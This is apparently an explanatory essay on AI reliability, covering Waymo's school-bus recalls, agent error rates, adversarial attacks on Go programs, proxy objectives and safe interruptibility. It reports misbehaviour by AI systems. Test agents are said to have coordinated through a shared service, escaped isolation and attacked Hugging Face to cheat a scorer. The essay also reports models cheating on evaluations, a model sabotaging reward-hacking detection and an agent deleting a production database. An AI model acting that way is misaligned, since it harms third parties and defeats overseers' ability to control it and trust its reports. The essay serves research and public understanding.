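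The November fix could not have prevented this, because the software had stopped correctly and the wrong answer came from a person. That person was part of the system Waymo was relying on to handle rare cases. Fixing one cause of a rare failure leaves any others in place, and a company may not discover them until they lead to a failure.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year, and that Waymo was confident of doing better. He may be right, but his figure and the district's count are not enough to show it, because people drive far more in Austin than Waymo does. A comparison needs the number of times each group encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for its number, car by car.

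### Whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall had solved the problem. The agency wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Austin's own count had risen to 23 by late January, but at most nine of those incidents came after 5 November 2025, so NHTSA must have identified other incidents, either later or elsewhere.

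The fix may still have reduced the rate of violations, even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about eight weeks, whereas the period since then includes roughly 36 weeks of school. If there had been one violation a week before the fix, and the fix had prevented three quarters of them, there would have been eight violations before it and nine after. However, the fix did not end the problem, although Waymo had told the district to expect that it would.

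Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Peña had spoken of thousands of encounters with school buses each week. If that means 2,000, and there were about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November, Waymo's cars had roughly 40,000 encounters without a citation. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the citation rate of 3 in 40,000, or about one per 13,000 encounters.

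That would be a good record, but many of the encounters may have been with buses that were moving normally, which do not test the behaviour in question. The true number of violations could also be higher, because a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

Waymo's record on crashes looks much better than its record with school buses. In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. This is Waymo's own figure, and it depends on a comparison with human drivers who face similar roads and traffic. Still, injuries are common enough that 100 million miles of driving provides some evidence about their rate. At the average rates in Kalra and Paddock's paper, human drivers would have had about 77 injuries but only one death over that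 distance, so the same mileage provides much less evidence about whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

Raw crash totals are a poor measure of reliability. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California up to 19 November 2026. Without data on the miles each company drove or who was at fault, this count mostly reflects Waymo's share of the autonomous vehicles there.

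Some comparisons with people rely on a model of what a person would have done. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and she had minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and estimated, using its peer-reviewed model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

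Self-driving taxis can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly around school buses. None of the bus violations caused a collision, so they do not appear in the crash statistics, and stopped school buses are a tiny share of what a taxi encounters in a day.

Other unusual situations have caused trouble since. In May 2026 Waymo filed a recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo then filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a police officer directs traffic, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported. The junction recall followed a collision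 in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Each of these situations is rare, but a large fleet encounters some rare situation every day.

### Errors that accumulate over a task

For an AI agent, a failure that is rare at each step can be common over a whole task. If every step succeeds with probability 0.99, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the task, then the chance of completing 100 steps is

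0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent could make an error on only about one step in 10,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating that error rate would take about 30,000 steps without a mistake.

Real agents usually do better than this calculation suggests, because one error need not ruin the task. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, read the error message and try again. If it fixes nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and its chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. But an agent can only recover from errors that it can both notice and undo. The Replit assistant that deleted a production database could not just try again. Asking for help can also fail, as it did when Waymo's remote assistant gave a wrong answer.

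Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at step 3 may go wrong at most of the steps that follow. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more tasks with no errors, so the success rate is higher than 37%, but the tasks that fail contain many errors. Researchers therefore have to measure performance on long tasks directly, because a per-step error rate is not enough to predict it.

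METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours. For an 80% success rate, it was only roughly one hour.

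This gap is much wider than a steady risk of error would produce. If the model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. The model evidently fails at a fair number of short tasks for reasons other than their length. METR fits a curve that allows for this, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

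where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Horizons of 12 hours and one hour correspond to a β of about 0.56. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 11 seconds. Nobody should take that number literally, since it lies far outside the range where the curve has much data behind it. It does show how little a 50% horizon can tell an employer who needs work to be right almost every time.

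The 12-hour figure is uncertain. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and its first estimate, about 14.5 hours, had a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of these tasks involve software and have answers that a program can check, so the horizon may be quite different for other work. The result also depends on how METR counts runs in which a model cheated.

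### Running the same task again

A time horizon does not show whether an agent fails at the same tasks every time, which is what the outcome consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues measures. The formula comes from the variance of an agent's results on one task, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the success rate p is 0.5. The score subtracts the variance, as a share of this maximum, from 1:

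1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)².

The score is 0 at p = 0.5 and 0.64 at p = 0.9. An agent with p = 0.9 usually succeeds, but it has only a 59% chance of completing the same task five times in a row, which helps justify the low score.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task only five times, which makes the score somewhat too high. Five tosses of a fair coin can't split evenly, so a completely erratic agent would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0. The true results are therefore, if anything, slightly worse than the published ones.

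Outcome consistency is one of their 12 metrics, which they applied to two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline service desk where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

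| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, choice of actions, order of actions and cost across repeated runs | Outcomes vary in all models; agents choose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope with faults and formats; rewording still hurts many |
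| Predictability | Stated confidence against actual results | Confidence now matches average success better; it often fails to pick out the wrong answers |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how much harm follows | Newer models break fewer rules; severe breaches are rare but still occur |

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and most agents still coped. Yet some did noticeably worse when a request changed from "cancel my subscription" to something like "end my plan". This is surprising, because one would expect a broken tool to cause more trouble than a reworded request. Testing an agent with only one wording of each instruction can therefore miss a weakness that customers will soon find.

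Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways and does not always use the same one. The small overall gain in reliability came mostly from τ-bench, while scores on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended, barely improved.

Some apparent unreliability came from faults in the tests. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks. Predictability and safety scores were better on these for almost every agent, but consistency did not reliably improve, so faulty tasks do not explain why agents give different results from one run to the next.

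The study used a language model to judge whether agents had broken the safety rules, and the model may have made mistakes. Each benchmark was run with only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and another might have given different results. Readers of an earlier version also found a mistake in the stated formula for outcome consistency, which the published version corrects.

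One could also object that consistency is not always desirable, since a person looking for ideas does not want the same list every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving out metrics that do not suit the job. They also argue that how reliable an agent must be should depend on who checks its work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can use an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten, but a company probably cannot let the same agent issue refunds unattended.

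These tests are far too small to show that severe failures are rare. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 trials, so by the rule of three, even an agent with no severe breach in any of them could have a rate of up to 2.3%. Repeated runs of one task are not independent, and if each task counts only once, the bound rises to about 11%. US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error. The regulators also set design requirements, including that flight-critical software always behave the same way given the same inputs. Current agents do not meet this requirement. Their results varied between runs even when Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in the models that allow it.

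## Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple attacks

Road mileage and repeated benchmark runs show how often a system fails on the cases that happen to come up, but someone who wants the system to fail can search for its worst cases. A game-playing program's average performance depends mostly on the opponents it meets often, while its worst-case performance is its lowest win rate against any possible opponent.

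Nobody can test a program against every possible opponent, so experiments can only set an upper limit on its worst-case win rate. If one opponent beats the program 97% of the time, its worst-case win rate is at most 3%. Failing to find such an opponent proves much less, because a better search might find one.

For more than a decade, researchers have been able to make image classifiers fail with small, deliberate changes to a picture. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt cites these adversarial examples as a finding that persists as systems grow. But the classifiers were not consistently better than people, and much greater skill might remove the weakness. Researchers can test this in Go, where programs are superhuman.

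### Why Go should be an easy case

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, and Go programs have become stronger since.

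*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) gives several reasons to expect superhuman Go programs to withstand hostile opponents. They play far better than any human. An attacker can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking a language model can type almost anything. Making an image classifier resistant to hostile inputs can reduce its accuracy somewhat on ordinary ones, but Go has no such conflict, because a move that works against every opponent is a good move.

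The programs also train by playing against themselves. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to explore possible continuations. Its developers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. KataGo plays games against itself, and the network learns to imitate the moves that the search preferred and to predict who won. Idealised versions of self-play provably end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

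In practice, self-play covers only a tiny fraction of the game's possible positions. Positions that neither copy of the program steers towards rarely appear in the training data. If both copies misjudge such a position in the same way, neither exploits the error, so the games do little to expose it.

One such position involves a cyclic group, a group whose stones form a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network estimates a group's safety by adding up the empty points next to it, passing the count along from stone to stone. On a ring, the count could go round and include the same points twice. Wu estimated that this method works in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to correct it. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.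 If so, the method is a shortcut, like relying on the scanner mark on an X-ray, though it fails far less often.

### An attacker that amateurs can beat

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023; first published in 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The program started with random settings and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side of the games. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal settings. They began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the program improved.

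Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but a hand-written rule about when to pass stopped it completely. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, which found the cyclic weakness. It leads KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

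The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting much stronger than the best human players, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It won 82% when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% when KataGo used 10 million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at 10 million visits could be from about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits each move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

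Training the attacker took a lot of computation, about 14% as much as training KataGo, but it did not produce a generally better Go program. The attacker loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in ordinary play. It therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a particular flaw.

Two other superhuman programs have the same flaw. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against either program.

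People can use the method too. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) identifies the person who beat KataGo as Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers. He studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since beaten several more programs in the same way. Finding the weakness took thousands of days of processor time, but a good player who has seen some examples can exploit it.

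### Three attempts at a defence

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The known attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues retested this defence after KataGo had received much more of the same training, and they also tested two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The second addressed KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might have trouble recognising a large ring. They replaced it with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained the transformer from scratch by self-play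 to the level of top human players.

| Defence | Against the original attacker | Against attackers trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in self-play (version of December 2023) | Never lost | Lost 65% of games at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Largely resistant | Lost 42% at 65,536 visits to the ninth-round attacker, and 81% at 512 visits to a separately trained one |
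| Transformer network | Lost 2.5% at 512 visits | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

All three defences failed against new attackers, but the first two made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, research organisation FAR.AI's summary of the work, reports that the new attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The separately trained attacker in the second row won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions per move, but it needed less than 5% of the computation spent on the program it was attacking.

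Most of the successful attackers again used cyclic groups, with small changes in the shape of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to handle. The exception was a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. Wu added examples of it and of a newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

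Tseng and colleagues attribute the failures to defences that do not generalise efficiently and training that lacks diversity. A program that has learned to handle one kind of ring can still misjudge another, and if it plays only against a copy of itself, it may never explore the positions that would reveal its mistakes. Changing the network to a transformer while keeping self-play left the weakness in place, which supports the second explanation.

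Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, Wu described how the two gaps combine. Cyclic groups vary in size, interior space and the strength of the groups around them, so the number of possible combinations is enormous. Self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups fairly well, but too little of what the network learns there carries over to cyclic groups. An attacker needs only one combination that the network gets wrong. Wu gave a similar account of the gift attack, which depends on a rule that almost never changes who wins. The network's predictions in these positions did not vary with the rule.

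Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. The obstacle is producing the collection, which in their nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computation as the defensive training. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, and using defences that keep learning during an attack.

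Combining the two kinds of network has shown some promise. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Each network played 720 games against the original attacker, starting from positions that already contained a cyclic group. The attacker won 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, so the study does not show how a mixed network would do after self-play. The researchers also did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, a test that every defence in the table failed.

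KataGo's public training project began moving its self-play to transformers in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. Since the earlier transformer failed, there is little reason to expect this change alone to remove the weakness, but a stronger network with more training against cyclic positions may well be harder to attack.

### From Go to language models

The Go experiments show that very strong average performance does not guarantee good worst-case performance. KataGo was certain to have some weakness, since nobody can compute perfect play in a game this complex. But it was surprising that a program so far above human level had a weakness that a person could learn to exploit, and that the weakness remained after several deliberate attempts to remove it.

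These results do not show that every general-purpose system has a weakness that is as easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. If the weakness comes from self-play against a near-identical opponent, language models may be less affected, because they learn first from text by a vast number of different people. Few attackers could obtain 14%, or even 5%, of the computation that goes into a leading language model, though Pelrine's wins show that they might not need to if someone else had already found the weakness. But language models also lack some of KataGo's advantages, since they accept a far wider range of inputs and have to refuse some requests while remaining helpful with others.

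Direct measurements on language models are therefore more informative than the analogy. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most of their tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones.

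Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably protect it from attack. In one family of models, the success rate of an attack on judgements of film reviews fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one about 50 times smaller.

Training on examples of attacks helped much more. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same resistance. They were also better at resisting slightly modified attacks, but no model reliably resisted attacks that had changed more, much as training KataGo against one ring failed to protect it from others.

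Howe and colleagues also asked who gains when both sides spend more. For a fixed success rate, the relation they found is roughly

attack cost ∝ (cost of defensive training)^s, with s below 1.

If s were 0.6, doubling the compute used for defensive training would force an attacker to use only about 1.5 times as much (2^0.6 ≈ 1.5). An attacker who also doubled their compute would therefore succeed more often than before. Attackers had this advantage at every model size compared, but larger models were harder to attack to begin with. If that trend continued, defence could eventually require less compute than attack. The trend would have to continue well beyond 14 billion parameters, and companies also protect their models with separate filters, which the study did not include.

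More recent results are consistent with this. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared three models from one family, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that larger models took more computation to attack but were not necessarily more resistant to the same degree, since part of the increase came from the extra computation needed for each query. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training a language model alongside an attacker that kept improving, much like the nine rounds in Go. Three attack methods that adapt to the model they target succeeded in 45% to 62% of cases against the original model and 7% to 25% against the trained one. This is a large improvement, but all three methods already existed, and the defences in Go failed against attackers trained specifically to beat them.

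Reasoning time in language models is the closest parallel to KataGo's search, since both let the system compute more before it commits to an answer. The published version of Howe and colleagues' paper cites a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues, which suggests that more reasoning time can reliably make language models more resistant to attack. More search also made KataGo more resistant, but increasing its share of wins against the cyclic attacker from 3% to 28% took about 2,400 times as much search, from 4,096 to 10 million visits.

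## Systems that pursue the measured objective instead of the intended one

KataGo's training rewarded it for winning, which was what its developers wanted, so its losses to the cyclic attack were failures of skill. Outside board games, designers can rarely measure what they want so directly. Instead, they train a system to predict or increase something they can measure, called a proxy objective. The system can become very good at the measured task and still do the wrong thing, and making it more capable may not help.

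### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need help most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. This seemed reasonable, since sicker people usually need more treatment, and insurers already have the data.

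But a patient's cost depends on how much care they get as well as on how ill they are:

cost = need × spending per unit of need.

Ranking patients by cost matches ranking them by need only if spending per unit of need is the same for everyone. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because they had less access to care. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore have ranked Black patients below White patients who were no sicker. Leaving race out of the software's inputs did not prevent the error, because the difference was already in the costs it learned to predict.

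The usual check of comparing accuracy across groups would have missed this problem because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, the software predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. Testing at a second hospital, which exposed the X-ray networks' shortcuts, would probably have missed it too, because unequal access to care is common across the United States.

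The hospital in the study automatically flagged patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the flagged group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (Some later summaries, such as *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, can be misread as saying that 46.5% of Black patients would have qualified.)

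A real model cannot reproduce that ideal selection, because it has to predict who will be ill. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model on the same kind of data to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of cost, the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. They then worked with the developer on a target that combined health and cost. In a national data set of 3.7 million patients, Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and the new target reduced that gap by 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre, but the developer's national data showed the same bias.

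More data would not necessarily have corrected the error. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses this case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model identifies. Suppose that people who live far from a clinic visit it less often but are just as ill. Adding distance to the inputs would improve the prediction of cost but worsen the ranking by need. Cost is a bad proxy for need, but if a hospital's aim is to control spending, cost is the right target and the software did its job well.

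### Facebook's points for anger

The health software only predicted costs, whereas a social media feed also influences the behaviour it measures, because people can react only to the posts they see. Facebook ordered posts partly by the reactions it expected from each user, using a score that in simplified form was

score = Σ (points for a reaction) × (predicted probability of that reaction).

From 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave five points to an emoji reaction, including the angry face, and one point to a "like". Suppose a calm post has a 12% chance of a like, and a provocative one has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of an angry face. The calm post scores 0.12 and the provocative one 0.15, so the provocative post ranks higher even though people are slightly less likely to react to it.

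The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) used leaked company documents to describe the consequences. Facebook's data scientists had confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse and poor-quality news. The company cut the points for anger in stages, to zero in September 2020. Its staff found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were just as active as before, so the extra points had made the feed worse by Facebook's own standards.

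There is much less evidence that the ranking changed what people thought. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. On Facebook, they spent much less time and saw fewer uncivil posts but more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, including their hostility to the other party, did not measurably change.

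This experiment might have missed a slower effect, or one that works through society as a whole, since the volunteers' friends still had ranked feeds and publishers still wrote for those feeds. Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison was milder than usual. Even so, a large effect on individual users within three months seems unlikely. The evidence that engagement ranking polarised people is weak, although the case against what it showed them is strong.

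### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A system can also pursue the wrong goal even when its designers have measured the right thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. Here the agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which it runs and jumps through computer-generated levels and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

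The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

"Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned exactly the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training could favour one over the other. Placing the coin elsewhere in even a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much less common. Similarly, the X-ray program could do equally well in training by reading either a shadow or a scanner mark.

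One can tell goal misgeneralisation from a wrongly specified reward by checking how the designers' measure scores the bad behaviour. Facebook's formula gave provocative posts a high score, so the fault was in the formula, and more varied posts would not have fixed it. CoinRun's reward gives the agent nothing for running past the coin, so rewriting the reward would not help, but training on more varied levels would.

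The CoinRun agent may have learned only a habit of moving right, rather than a goal. Another of the experiments is harder to explain as a habit. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were always more chests than keys. In new levels with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could never use. It had learned to seek keys as though they were valuable in themselves, when in training they had been a means to a reward.

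### How an agent learns to avoid interruption

An agent usually loses some reward when it is switched off, and this alone can teach it to avoid being switched off. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) analyzes when this happens. In its example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so the robot earns more reward for it. But when it rains, a person stops the robot and carries it indoors.

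Suppose a robot earns 10 points for fetching a box from outside and 6 for sorting boxes indoors, but half of its trips earn nothing because someone presses its stop button when it rains. A trip then earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points on average, so a robot that learns from these averages will stay indoors, although its designers want it to go out. If it could disable the button and lose only one point for doing so, every trip would earn 9 points, and it would learn to disable the button.

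The robot learns to avoid interruptions the same way it would learn to avoid a route with heavy traffic. The calculation contains nothing about survival, and the robot does not have to fear being switched off or even have a concept of itself.

Some learning methods do not have this problem. Many store an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target that depends on r, the reward just received, and s′, the new situation. Ignoring any discount for delay, the targets of two standard methods are

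- Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next;
- Q-learning: r + max Q(s′, b), where b ranges over all the actions that the agent could take next.

When a person forces the robot to return from outside, Sarsa updates its estimate for going out with the value of "return", which is 0. Over many trips, that estimate settles around 5. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, which is fetching a box, so its estimate stays at 10 no matter how often the person intervenes. The Q-learning robot keeps choosing to go outside and does not learn to resist being brought back.

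Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The result holds only if interruptions work by overriding the agent's choice of action, and if the agent still gets enough uninterrupted experience to learn what its actions are worth. If the designers also deducted points for every interruption, Q-learning could learn to avoid being interrupted.

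The proof covers what an agent learns from interruptions, but an agent that can plan might work out, without ever having been interrupted, that being stopped would keep it from finishing a task. Developers also tend to train language models by methods closer to Sarsa, which reinforce whatever the model did in runs that scored well. If developers score an interrupted run as a failure, training will on average reinforce behaviour that keeps runs going.

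### Reward hacking in language models

Reward hacking was already familiar in games by 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. It scored about 20% higher than human players.

Language models, unlike the boat, can often represent what their designers want. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a study of models that cheated in METR's tests. The researchers read the models' chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before it acts or answers. METR concluded that the models were aware that the cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway. Better understanding of instructions had therefore not solved the problem.

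Later that year, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether learning to cheat has wider effects. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), they gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to do worse on tests of quite different behaviour. When asked to help with software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, though nobody had trained it to do so.

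Ordinary safety training fixed the model's behaviour in chat-like conversations but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks worked better. It cheated just as much, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came less from the cheating itself than from learning to do something forbidden. The study does not show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them.

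Cheating also makes capability hard to measure. When METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider the results robust. The lowest estimate is the most relevant to an employer who wants the work done honestly, since a cheated task is of no use to them.

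### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, cheating on a test led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI developers use to share models and data. OpenAI and METR each published an account of the attack on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accompanied a longer technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI.

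The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. In each task, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text, the "flag", as proof of success. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI ran each agent on an isolated virtual computer, intending to keep it away from the internet and from other agents. It ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

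According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, which makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. When agents began to discuss their tasks with one another, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among these 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

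The agents could do this because OpenAI had given them access to a shared service for installing software, and one of them found a way to leave messages there. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. They also got access to the internet. From 11 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, running their own commands on dozens of its servers and obtaining passwords and some private data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs before it detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it with the attack the next day.

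About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never used the message board. More than 90% of the agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined in.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

METR found that many of the agents already had the answers when they broke into Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents had a method for cheating on any ExploitGym task within four hours. However, some of them had read the published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They set out to make the cheating look legitimate or to interfere with the scoring, and hoped to find records on Hugging Face that would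 show how the scorer worked.

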